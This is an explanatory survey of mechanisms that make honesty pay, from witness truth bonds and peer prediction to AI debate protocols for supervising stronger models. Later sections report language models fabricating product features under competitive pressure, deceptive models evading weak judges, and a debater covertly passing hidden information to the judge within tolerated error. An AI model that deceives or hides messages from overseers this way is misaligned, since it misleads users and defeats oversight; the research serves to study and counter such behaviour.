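*Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* (Cooter and Emons, 2000) applies this kind of calculation to witnesses who have a stake in a trial. It proposes that such a witness post a "truth bond", money the witness forfeits if later evidence shows the testimony to be wrong.

In the worked example, a witness has seen something unfavourable to their own interests but is unsure of it. Reporting it hesitantly is worth 5 to the witness, while an equally hesitant but favourable account is worth 7, a gain of G = 2. Later evidence would contradict the favourable account with probability q = 2/3. The witness keeps the gain even if the account is contradicted, so the bond has to be G/q = 2 ÷ 2/3 = 3.

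The witness might also exaggerate how certain they are, so the bond rises with the confidence of the testimony.

| Testimony | Worth to the witness | Chance of contradiction | Bond | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, unsure (the truth) | 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Favourable, unsure | 7 | 2/3 | 3 | 5 |
| Unfavourable, certain | 11 | 1/3 | 18 | 5 |
| Favourable, certain | 17 | 2/3 | 33 | −5 |

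No false account leaves the witness better off than the truth. Two tie with it, but slightly larger bonds would break the ties. The least self-serving testimony requires no bond, so this witness loses nothing if later evidence wrongly contradicts the truth. A witness whose honest account is favourable does risk losing a bond. In Cooter and Emons's example, such a witness posts a bond of 3 and loses it a third of the time. The expected loss of 1 reduces the payoff from 7 to 6, which is still more than the 5 from a falsely unfavourable account.

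A witness who is wrong forfeits the bond even without meaning to deceive, but a perjury conviction requires a prosecutor to prove that the witness did not believe the statement. American courts also require the statement to be literally false, so a true but misleading answer is not perjury. These requirements protect honest witnesses, but they make convictions rare. Cooter and Emons report that federal prosecutors brought 87 perjury cases in 1997, out of nearly 50,000 criminal cases. We can't calculate q from these figures, because nobody knows how many witnesses lied. But if courts convicted one lying witness in a thousand, the penalty would have to be about a thousand times the gain from the lie to deter lying.

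Dropping the need to prove intent raises both q and e in the formula, so whether it helps depends on how often honest witnesses are mistaken. Perjury law also sets much the same penalty regardless of what the witness stood to gain or how likely they were to avoid being caught, while the bond depends on both. A neutral witness has nothing to gain and so posts no bond, which means the bond requirement doesn't discourage them from testifying.

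To set the size of the bond, Cooter and Emons suggest that the opposing side request it and pay the court a fair price, equal to the amount that side can expect to collect. For the witness with favourable news, the bond is 3 and the price is 1. The money can't go to the witness, because it would cancel out the expected loss that keeps the witness honest. They acknowledge a weakness in this suggestion but do not solve it. Once the witness has testified, both sides would do better to make a private deal and pay the court nothing, so the witness may not believe that the other side will ask for the full bond.

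The bond also covers only what a witness says, so it does not make anyone volunteer a fact that no lawyer asks about, unless the witness also posts a bond on the statement that they have left out nothing relevant. A party who benefits from the lie could offer to repay the witness for the lost bond, much as the husband could pay his wife not to object to his favourite dinner. If the evidence against one witness comes from another, q depends on what the second witness chooses to say. If the judge's decision determines whether a witness loses the bond, a witness with weak credentials may echo a more impressive witness rather than truthfully contradict them.

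Better incentives for witnesses can also change who testifies. Emons (2001), in *Perjury versus Truth-Revelation*, compares perjury rules with a mechanism that makes witnesses tell the truth. Under the truthful mechanism, a defendant does not call a witness with unfavourable news, so the court hears less testimony, but of higher quality. Emons concludes that a court that wants to be accurate should prefer the truthful mechanism.

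A court can partly make up for this by drawing conclusions from a witness's absence. Suppose that 30 per cent of defendants have a witness with good news, 30 per cent have one with bad news, and 40 per cent have none. If defendants call only the helpful witnesses, the court sees no witness in 70 per cent of cases, and in three out of seven of these the defendant is hiding bad news. A court that reasons this way will count the absence against the defendant. Emons finds that if the court draws correct inferences, the defendant has the same chance of winning under both rules, as judged before anyone knows what the witness saw.

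### Reporting the same thing repeatedly

When an agent has to make the same report many times, the designer has more chances to catch a lie. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) studies electricity customers with solar panels. The company wants to charge them for all the power they consume, but the meter shows only consumption minus production. Each customer therefore reports their total consumption and pays in proportion to the reported amount, which cannot be less than the meter reading. From the second report onwards, the customer also pays a penalty of r times any difference from the previous report.

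In the simplest version, a customer's true consumption never changes. In each period, the meter reveals all of it with probability p and otherwise shows zero. With T reports in all, the customer is honest throughout if and only if

r ≥ [1 − (1 − p)^T] / [p − p(1 − p)^(T−1)].

The two-report case shows where this comes from. Suppose that p is 0.2 and the meter shows zero in the first period. By reporting zero, the customer saves one period's charge now and has a 0.8 chance of saving another in the second period, for an average saving of 1.8 charges. The meter has a 0.2 chance of revealing the truth in the second period, in which case the customer pays a penalty of r charges. To offset the average saving, r must be at least 1.8/0.2 = 9.

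With ten reports, the minimum falls to about 5.2, and it approaches 1/p, which is 5, as the number of reports grows. In a very long series, a liar saves an average of five charges before the meter reveals the lie, and a penalty of five charges cancels that saving. This matches G/q for a gain of one charge and a detection probability of 0.2. A longer series therefore removes the extra amount that a short one requires, but it doesn't make up for a low chance of detection in each period. If r were 4 in a series of ten reports, the customer would lie until the meter first revealed the truth and be honest after that.

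If the meter can show any amount between zero and the customer's true consumption, no finite penalty makes customers completely honest, because the meter may never show the full amount. A finite penalty can still make them nearly honest. If every reading in that range is equally likely, a reading has a 0.2 chance of being above 80 per cent of the true figure. The penalty of about 5.2 then guarantees that the customer will report at least 80 per cent of their consumption in each of ten reports.

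Wu and colleagues also consider customers who have the same true consumption, D, and split a fixed cost C in proportion to what they report. For two customers, the minimum penalty is the figure above multiplied by C/(2D). It is the same whether the designer wants honesty to be a dominant strategy or only an equilibrium, because reporting zero saves a customer C/2 whether or not the other is honest. It cuts the customer's share from C/2 to nothing if the other is honest, and from C to C/2 if the other also reports zero.

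In larger groups, making honesty dominant takes a larger penalty than making it an equilibrium. When p is 0.2, the penalty must be 1.8 times as large for three customers and about 4.9 times as large for twenty. Lying saves a customer more when the others lie too, because the only honest customer in a group pays the whole cost.

All of these figures depend on true consumption staying roughly constant. If it varied a lot, honest customers would pay penalties for accurate reports.

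### Paying two people to agree

If nobody can ever check a statement, q is zero and the schemes above fail. The designer can still ask two people about the same thing and pay each an amount M if their reports agree.

Suppose that two honest reports agree with probability 0.8, and that a lie agrees with an honest report with probability 0.2. If the other person is honest, an honest agent earns 0.8M on average and a liar earns 0.2M + G. Honesty is at least as good when

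M ≥ G/0.6.

The other person's report flags a lie with probability 0.8 and an honest statement with probability 0.2. If the agent keeps the gain from a lie and G is 100, then by the detection formula M must be at least 100/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 167.

However, the check works only if the other person is more likely than not to be honest. If the other person always reports the opposite of the truth, honesty earns 0.2M and lying earns 0.8M + G, so lying is better whatever M is. If the other person is honest with probability h and otherwise reports the opposite, M must be at least G/(1.2h − 0.6). The minimum rises to 333 when h is 0.75, and when h is 0.5 or less, no payment makes honesty the better choice. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium when M is large enough, but no M makes it a dominant strategy.

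A designer can often spend less by varying the payment than by paying the same amount for every agreement. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, calculate the cheapest payments with linear programming, a method of minimizing a cost subject to a list of conditions. In their example, customers review a plumber who is probably good. A customer who gets good service thinks there is an 86 per cent chance that the next customer will too, while one who gets bad service puts that chance at 43 per cent. If the plumber's fee is 1, a satisfied customer gains 0.06 from a false bad review, because it may lower the price and make the plumber more available. A dissatisfied customer gains 0.02 from a false good review. Writing any review costs the customer 0.01.

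The cheapest scheme pays 0.086 if both reviews are good, 0.1 if both are bad, and nothing if they differ. A satisfied customer earns an average of 0.86 × 0.086 = 0.074 by being honest. Lying earns 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.014 plus the outside gain of 0.06, which is also 0.074. A dissatisfied customer is indifferent too, so a slightly larger margin makes honesty strictly better. The average payment is 0.07, or 7 per cent of the plumber's fee.

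The payment for matching bad reviews has to be larger because a dissatisfied customer is less confident that another reviewer will agree. If the designer paid the same amount for either kind of match, each payment would have to be 0.143, and the average cost would be about 0.11. Earlier schemes used scoring rules, formulas that reward forecasters for stating their true probabilities. Jurca and Faltings find that these schemes would cost between 0.17 and 0.22 in the same example.

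Comparing each review with two others lowers the average payment to 0.055, and using three lowers it to 0.052. Making lies less useful saves more. If the review site discards some reviews that other customers' reports make doubtful, a false review is less likely to appear and is therefore worth less to its writer. With a filter that drops useful reviews at most 2 per cent of the time, the average payment falls to 0.02. A designer who doesn't know how much customers gain from lying can fix a budget and work out how large a gain it will offset. In the plumber example, an average payment of 0.07 deters any lie worth less than 0.047.

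### When everyone agrees on the same lie

Payments for agreement also reward people who agree on something false. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give a similar plumber example in which a customer receives $1.54 if both reviews are good and $2.62 if both are bad. If the other customer is honest, telling the truth earns $1 more than lying, whether the service was good or bad. If both are honest, each earns about $1.40 on average. But if both always report bad service, each earns $2.62, and neither gains by switching to the truth.

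No choice of payments removes this problem when the designer compares each good-or-bad report with only one other report. Jurca and Faltings show that always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are then both equilibria, and that at least one pays more than honesty.

The solution requires at least four reporters. The designer pays a reporter who agrees with all but one of the others, rather than one who agrees with all of them. With three other reports, a "bad" review earns money when exactly one of the others is good, and a "good" review earns money when exactly two are. The designer also pays a small extra amount to anyone who contradicts a unanimous group. Real services occasionally fail, so honest reviews often show this near-agreement, which never occurs in a group that always gives the same answer. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which all reporters follow the same fixed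 rule, provided they do not pay one another.

Two parties in a dialogue can't use this solution because each report can be compared with only one other. Jurca and Faltings say that even with more people, honesty cannot be a dominant strategy if all of them may collude. When some reporters are sure to be honest, a designer can try to make honesty dominant for the rest.

### Peer prediction for language models

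Peer prediction schemes reward people based on how their reports relate to other people's reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses one to score answers from language models. The scheme is meant for questions that are too hard for the people or models grading the answers.

Several models answer the same question. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, reads a second participant's answer, and then estimates again. The second participant's score is

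log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

If the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent, its author scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the estimate instead falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the score is log 0.5, or about −0.7. Every participant takes each role in turn. Nobody needs to know the right answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the participants.

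Qiu and colleagues show that it is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly if all the models start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. They also show that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. This avoids the problem with the plumber reviews, at least in theory. If all participants always gave the same answer, the expert could predict it without help, and the participants would all score zero. Without shared beliefs, the result holds approximately if the participants and experts are numerous and varied enough. Honesty is best only when the others are honest too, so it isn't a dominant strategy in this scheme. Other researchers have proposed versions in which each reporter answers several questions, aiming for a stronger guarantee that Yuqing Kong calls "dominantly truthful".

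Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second step recovered most of the lost accuracy using an expert with only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than having a judge with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judging was worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

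The score is far from reliable at detecting a lie on any single question. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on between 44 and 81 per cent of them, depending on the models used. At 44 per cent, rewarding the higher scorer would favour deception. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics but hardly at all in the humanities, and in general knowledge higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

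Whether honesty scores better also depends on how many of the other participants are deceptive. In one test with four participants, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. In another test, with a smaller expert, a model generally scored better by being honest even when most of the others were deceptive. So the weakness didn't appear in both tests, but a designer who doesn't know how many participants are lying can't rule it out.

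*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit on training that depends only on a model's behaviour. During training, an honest model may give exactly the same answers as one that has learned to say whatever the evaluator would accept. The two differ only on later questions that the evaluator would get wrong. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training cannot guarantee an honest model unless something other than behaviour favours it. The theorem leaves open the possibility that such training often works.

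### Penalties based on complaints

Online marketplaces can't check most product descriptions, but they hear from dissatisfied customers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulate a market in which language models act as merchants and write their own listings. A merchant can attract buyers by inventing features, such as "fully waterproof". When the models were under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were false, even though they were instructed to be honest.

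The platform sees only the rate of complaints, D. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The platform lowers a merchant's reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ is slightly above the normal rate of mistaken complaints, so honest merchants pay no penalty for them. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations, because buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice a lie. In the simulations, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6, so a merchant with a perfect reputation faced a penalty 4.6 times as severe as one with a reputation of zero. A merchant with a lower reputation sells less.

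This design kept honest merchants' sales at 100 per cent of their normal level, compared with 91 per cent under a strong penalty with no threshold. But the threshold also leaves room for some lying. A perfectly calculating merchant can invent features up to the level

m × p_false/(p_det − p_false)

without any penalty, where p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains, p_false is the chance that a satisfied one does, and m is the margin by which τ exceeds p_false. The denominator is q − e from the basic formula. As the two chances get closer, the merchant can lie more, until complaints no longer deter it at all. Yang and colleagues suggest that the only remedy at that point is a better complaint signal.

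The merchants in the experiments did not calculate this carefully. When Yang and colleagues applied the penalty with only a generic prompt to reflect, the rate of false claims barely changed, even though lying now reduced the merchants' sales. The rate fell sharply only when the software also added a note after each drop in reputation, with a reminder to watch reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. In a version where the note stayed in place after the first drop, the rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

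Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since merchants that faced no penalty went on lying. But those merchants never saw the note, because their reputations never fell. When the researchers showed a note in every round, merchants became honest even when there was no penalty for lying. The wording of the note may explain part of the effect. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting a penalty for lying. For these merchants, at least, a penalty that should have made honesty more profitable did little until something highlighted it.

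## Can honesty be dominant in a debate before a judge?

When a checker catches few lies, the rewards must be large to make honesty worthwhile. Debate is meant to catch more lies by giving the checking to someone who wants to find them. Two debaters argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge awards a prize to the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's lies, but also to tell lies that the other can't expose.

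### A prize for winning

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate before a judge as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question, make statements about it, and try to convince a human judge. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Suppose that the prize is 1 and that both debaters know the right answer and can choose which answer to defend. If both defend the right answer, or both a wrong one, each wins half the time. If they disagree, let L be the chance that the wrong answer wins. Debater A's average payoff is then:

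| | B defends the right answer | B defends a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A defends the right answer | 1/2 | 1 − L |
| A defends a wrong answer | L | 1/2 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy if and only if L is at most 1/2, so a prize for the winner rewards honesty only if the truth is at least as easy to defend as a lie. A larger prize doesn't help, because it multiplies every payoff in the table by the same number.

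Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that ideal debaters would then never lie, provided that lies are easier to refute than truths.

In a trial, the debaters can't choose their sides. An honest debater on the wrong side must concede and earns nothing. A lie with a 1 per cent chance of success earns 1 per cent of the prize on average, so a larger prize can't make honesty the better choice for that debater.

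The wrong answer can also win without anyone lying. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a "feature debate", in which two debaters take turns revealing facts. Each wants the judge's final belief to be close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. The debaters make only true statements, because the paper assumes that an opponent would point out any lie and the judge would check and punish it. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has time to reveal, either debater can settle the question alone, and the debate leads to the truth. If it depends on even one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible.

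A claim that many things are all true is especially hard to defend. Suppose the question is whether all ten crates in a shipment are intact. The judge initially thinks each crate is as likely to be damaged as intact, and each debater can open five. If all ten are intact, the honest debater opens five, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. Five crates stay unopened, so the judge gives the true answer a probability of (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent.

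A debater can also stall by raising serious-sounding problems that each take the opponent a turn to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest a test for failures like these. If reversing the order of speaking would change the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth.

### A reward for conceding

A debater in the wrong might stop arguing if conceding paid enough. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the literature on debate. Suppose that the prize is 1 and that a debater who concedes receives c. One debater wins 30 per cent of the time by lying when it is in the wrong, and 80 per cent of the time when it is in the right. It does best to concede when wrong if c is at least 0.3, and to keep arguing when right if c is at most 0.8, so the reward must satisfy

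0.3 ≤ c ≤ 0.8.

These limits resemble those on the honesty reward W, but they depend on chances of winning instead of payoffs. The opponent wins 70 per cent of the time when it is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong, so its reward must be between 0.2 and 0.7. Any reward from 0.3 to 0.7 is within both debaters' limits.

If the first debater is unsure which side is right and assigns probability b to being right itself, it expects to win with probability 0.3 + 0.5b. With a reward of 0.55, it concedes when b is below 1/2 and argues when b is above it.

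Conceding is not yet a dominant strategy for a debater who is wrong, because a debater who holds out could win the whole prize if the opponent concedes. The designer can prevent this by paying both debaters c whenever either concedes, as Fan and Toni pay both agents when a claim fails. The table shows the first debater's payoffs when c is 0.5.

| First debater | Opponent argues | Opponent concedes |
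|---|---|---|
| in the wrong, concedes (honest) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| in the wrong, argues | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| in the right, argues (honest) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| in the right, concedes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Honesty is now never worse than the alternative. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the total reward is no larger than the original prize and the debaters gain nothing by colluding. The drawback is that, if debaters can choose which answer to defend, one who picks a wrong answer and then concedes gets 0.5, the same as one who picks the right answer and whose opponent concedes.

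The table also assumes that an opponent who argues does so competently. A liar facing someone who neither concedes nor answers might win 95 per cent of the time, and would then concede only for a reward of at least 0.95. But a reward that high would also lead the first debater to concede when it was right. For honesty to be dominant in the full sense, the judge must be able to recognize a weak case without much help from the other side.

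### Scoring every statement

In the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes a different way to encourage concessions. The judge scores each statement as the debate goes on. A debater gains 1 point for a rebuttal that seems decisive, and its opponent loses 2. Conceding scores 0. After each turn, the debate has some chance of ending.

In Demski's example, someone who has found $100 asks two AI systems what to do with it. One suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the finder may have to move to a building that bans pets, and recommends donuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second concedes. By the end, each system has gained 1 point and lost 2.

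The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate might end before the opponent can answer a lie. Let p be the chance of this, and suppose the opponent rebuts every lie it has time to answer. If a rebuttal lost the liar only 1 point, a lie would bring an average of 1 − (1 − p) = p, so lying would raise the liar's average score for any p above 0. With a loss of 2, a lie brings an average of 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below 1/2.

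Kovařík argued that the payoffs should stay zero-sum, because debaters with a shared interest may stop pointing out each other's flaws. For example, mentioning a flaw might raise a debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but have a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the one who noticed the flaw may do better to ignore it.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in the comments on Demski's essay. If every statement, true or false, has a rebuttal that would convince the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. The concession reward has the same weakness. When the judge can't tell truth from lies, both sides win half the time, and the only reward within the limits is 0.5, which leaves every debater indifferent.

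Shah also pointed out that the 2-point loss can protect liars. A debater who truthfully rebuts a lie gains 1 point, but then loses 2 if the liar finds a convincing false reply. If the chance of such a reply is above 1/2, the honest debater does better by conceding.

According to Shah, an ordinary zero-sum prize is enough if the debate is long enough for honest arguments to reach a point that has no convincing rebuttal. Demski came to agree that the essay gave little reason to prefer the other scoring, but still thought that even if false rebuttals always existed, they might be harder to find than true ones. Both positions depend on the judge being harder to fool than to inform, which no scoring rule can ensure.

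### Debaters who cannot lie

Even if the judge can check every statement, the debaters can still choose which true statements to make. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) considers a listener who wants to know which of two positions is supported by at least three of five equally important facts. The debaters know all five facts, but the listener has time for only two arguments. If only one debater speaks, and wins by presenting any two favourable facts, the listener reaches the wrong conclusion in 10 of the 32 possible cases.

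The best rule gives the wrong result in three cases. One debater presents a fact, the other replies with a different one, and the listener decides in advance which replies count against which facts. For example, only fact 2 might count as a reply to fact 1, even though fact 3 is just as important. This makes it harder for a debater with few favourable facts to win by choosing them well.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, apply a similar idea on a larger scale. A politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity, and two economists disagree. One has 32 historical examples supporting their side and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which and has time to check only four from each. An economist who submits a false example loses at once. Both can easily find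 four true examples, so the politician can't tell from the examples which economist has more support.

The politician can solve this by testing how many examples each economist has to choose from. He or she might announce that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The number of letters is irrelevant to wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify.

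In a more systematic version, the politician randomly ranks every set of four examples that either economist might submit, and publishes the ranking. Whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the one with 8 can form 70, so the wrong economist wins with probability

70/(35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.2 per cent.

Each economist's dominant strategy is to submit their highest-ranked set, which they can do without knowing the other's examples. But this is not honesty in the sense of stating everything relevant, because each economist still leaves out all the evidence for the other side. The politician takes this omission into account.

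If the economists know each other's examples, another method makes the politician right at least 99.99 per cent of the time. The politician randomly highlights about 0.45 per cent of the possible sets, and a highlighted set beats any set that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted sets, the politician randomly chooses the winner in advance. On average, the economist with more examples has about 162 highlighted sets and the other has 0.3. The first can therefore almost always find a set that beats every set the second could submit, but needs to know the second's possible sets to find it.

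In general, the ranking method's error depends on the ratio between the numbers of arguments available to the two sides. If the right side has ten times as many as the wrong side, the wrong side wins 1 time in 11. Heckett and Conitzer construct cases in which no rule could cut this error by much more than half if debaters can't see each other's arguments. If debaters can see them, the error can shrink faster than any fixed power of the ratio.

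Finding a perfect rule is much harder than finding a good one. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule always picks the right winner is NP-complete. Writing a rule out in full may also be impractical. The rule for a politician who recognizes 200 historical periods would be a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. The low error rates depend on the side that is right having many more arguments, which is plausible for historical examples but not for every dispute.

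### Splitting a claim into smaller ones

For questions that aren't settled by counting examples, Irving and colleagues proposed that one debater support a claim with several smaller claims and the other pick one it thinks is false. They repeat this until the judge can check what remains.

However, the challenger has to be able to find the false part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which neither debater can. One debater falsely claims that a large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that a factor exists, but finding it could take an impractically long time, so the challenger knows that the argument is wrong but not which range contains the factor.

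*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a protocol that allows an honest debater with limited computing power to win, but the debaters must write out the whole argument. The 2025 protocol avoids this. One debater, Alice, splits up the claim, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then disputes one estimate, saying whether it is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, her reward is proportional to Bob's error. If neither knows which of 100 ranges contains the factor, Bob can give each range a 1 per cent chance, and Alice can expect to gain very little.

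Honesty is not a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a result about Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. Bob can compete successfully against any dishonest strategy, but how he does so depends on which one Alice chose. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on some of them.

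### A protocol with dominant strategies

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a simpler protocol and prove that it makes honesty dominant for both debaters. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her claim into smaller ones, labelling each true or false. All parties have agreed beforehand how the labels combine, for instance by majority.
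2. Bob checks whether a few wrong labels could overturn the claim. If they could, he challenges it as too sensitive, and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice defends her label for it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the one claim that remains. Alice wins if her label is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose Alice says that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and labels 66 of them as supporting it. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers really do, so at least 17 of the 66 labels are wrong. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or just over 1/4, of finding a wrong label without knowing where the errors are. If she had labelled only 50 papers as supporting it, her claim could be false with just one wrong label, and his chance of finding it could be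 as low as 1/50.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number called ρ (rho). Bob gives each label a weight so that any set of labels whose errors would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Bob then picks each smaller claim with a probability proportional to its weight, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error. In the example, each of the 66 labels gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, ρ is 50.

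If Alice's original claim is false and she keeps ρ within the agreed limit, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error at each round. Over d rounds, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ^d. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64, so repeating the debate 300 times would catch a false claim more than 99 per cent of the time. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean examining 99³ final claims, or nearly a million. The number of repetitions needed grows in proportion to ρ^d, so with a limit of 4, each extra round quadruples it.

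No side reward is necessary. If Alice answers correctly and labels every part correctly, she wins whatever Bob does, because every path leads to a true label. If her answer is wrong, Bob wins almost every time by following the sampling rule, whatever she does. He doesn't need to know whether her answer is wrong. His strategy is dominant only up to a small error. If he knew where Alice had put a false label, he would do better to go straight to it than to sample, but with 300 repetitions this would raise his chance of winning by less than 1 percentage point.

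The reward must be larger if Alice also has something to gain outside the debate. Suppose she gains G whenever the judge accepts a wrong answer. By the detection formula, with no false alarms, her prize for winning must be at least (1 − q)G/q. If a single run decides the debate, q may be only 1/64, in which case the prize must be at least 63 times G. With 300 runs, a prize of less than 1 per cent of G is enough, but the judge may have to make up to 300 checks.

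The new protocol handles the same class of problems as the 2025 protocol, but it gives Bob a single rule that works against every strategy Alice might use. Its guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the earlier protocol's held only on average.

Both protocols assume that the judge answers the small final questions correctly. In Li and colleagues' model, the right answer to the original question is the one that follows from the judge's answers to the small ones, so a consistently biased judge would reward debaters for sharing the bias. If the judge instead wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true final claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 300 runs about 95 per cent of the time. A rule that convicted her after a single loss would punish an honest debater almost as often as a lying one.

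Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim and split the original claim in a way that isn't too sensitive. These requirements rule out many correct arguments. If a proof has 1,000 steps and every one is essential, ρ is 1,000, so with a limit of 4 Alice would lose even though she was right. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question the judge and has no other information about how the judge decides. Any such protocol needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρ^d.

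A debater can also win while using true or nearly true statements to pursue a hidden aim, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In the 2023 protocol, Alice reports probabilities, and the judge accepts small inaccuracies. By shifting her reports slightly within that margin, she can pass the judge information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small biases that persist from one round to the next, which reduces how much she can pass but gives the judge more work.

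## Do people tell the truth when honesty pays best?

The calculations so far assume that agents choose whatever pays them most. People who dislike lying might be honest for a smaller reward. Other people might lie even when honesty is a dominant strategy, because they don't realize that it is or because lying reduces their payoff very little.

### When the profitable choice requires a lie

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested whether a dislike of lying can break the kind of tie that a reward of v2 leaves. In their experiment, two workers each report whether they are a beginner or an expert. An expert always does better by saying so. A beginner who claims to be an expert gets higher pay but harder work, and the two cancel out. A beginner's payoffs in dollars are:

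| | Other worker reports "beginner" | Other worker reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "beginner" (honest) | 2 | 4 |
| Reports "expert" | 2 | 4 |

Honesty and lying are both dominant strategies for a beginner. But each worker gains $2 when the other claims to be an expert, so two beginners get $4 each if both lie and $2 each if both are honest. The couple planning dinner could strike a similar bargain by each hiding an objection. The lies hurt a third participant, who stands in for the employer and makes no choices. This person gets $5 if both reports are true, $3 if one is, and $1 if neither is.

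The 159 participants at Texas A&M University played ten rounds with changing partners, and the researchers paid them for one round chosen at random. Some workers had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", while others faced the same payoffs but typed "Option A" or "Option B". Beginners chose the deceptive option 80 per cent of the time with the neutral labels, but only 35 per cent of the time when it required an explicit lie.

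Brown and colleagues also gave beginners a financial reason to be honest. They added a third option, declining to answer, and set the payoffs so that a beginner who claimed to be an expert lost $2 if the other worker declined. Honesty was still a dominant strategy, but lying no longer was. With neutral labels, deceptive choices were only 12 points lower than before, which may have been due to chance. Workers seldom declined, so lying cost a beginner only about 5 cents on average. With both the third option and explicit labels, deceptive choices were 40 points lower than in the original neutral version.

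Participants may also have guessed from the explicit wording what the researchers hoped to see, so a dislike of lying may not explain the whole effect. Because a beginner lost nothing directly by being honest, the experiment doesn't show how much money people would give up to avoid a lie. Other experiments ask people to roll a die in private and pay them according to the number they report. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 90 papers on such experiments, with about 40,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

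### How a dislike of lying changes the reward

Let k now stand for the personal cost of telling a lie, measured in the same units as the payoffs. If hiding and fabricating both carry this cost, the range of rewards that work in Fan and Toni's dialogue widens to

v2 − k ≤ W ≤ v1 + k.

The smallest reward that works is therefore lower by k, but only if hiding feels like lying to the agent. An agent who dislikes saying anything false but doesn't mind keeping quiet still needs a reward of at least v2, and her dislike of lying only raises the upper limit.

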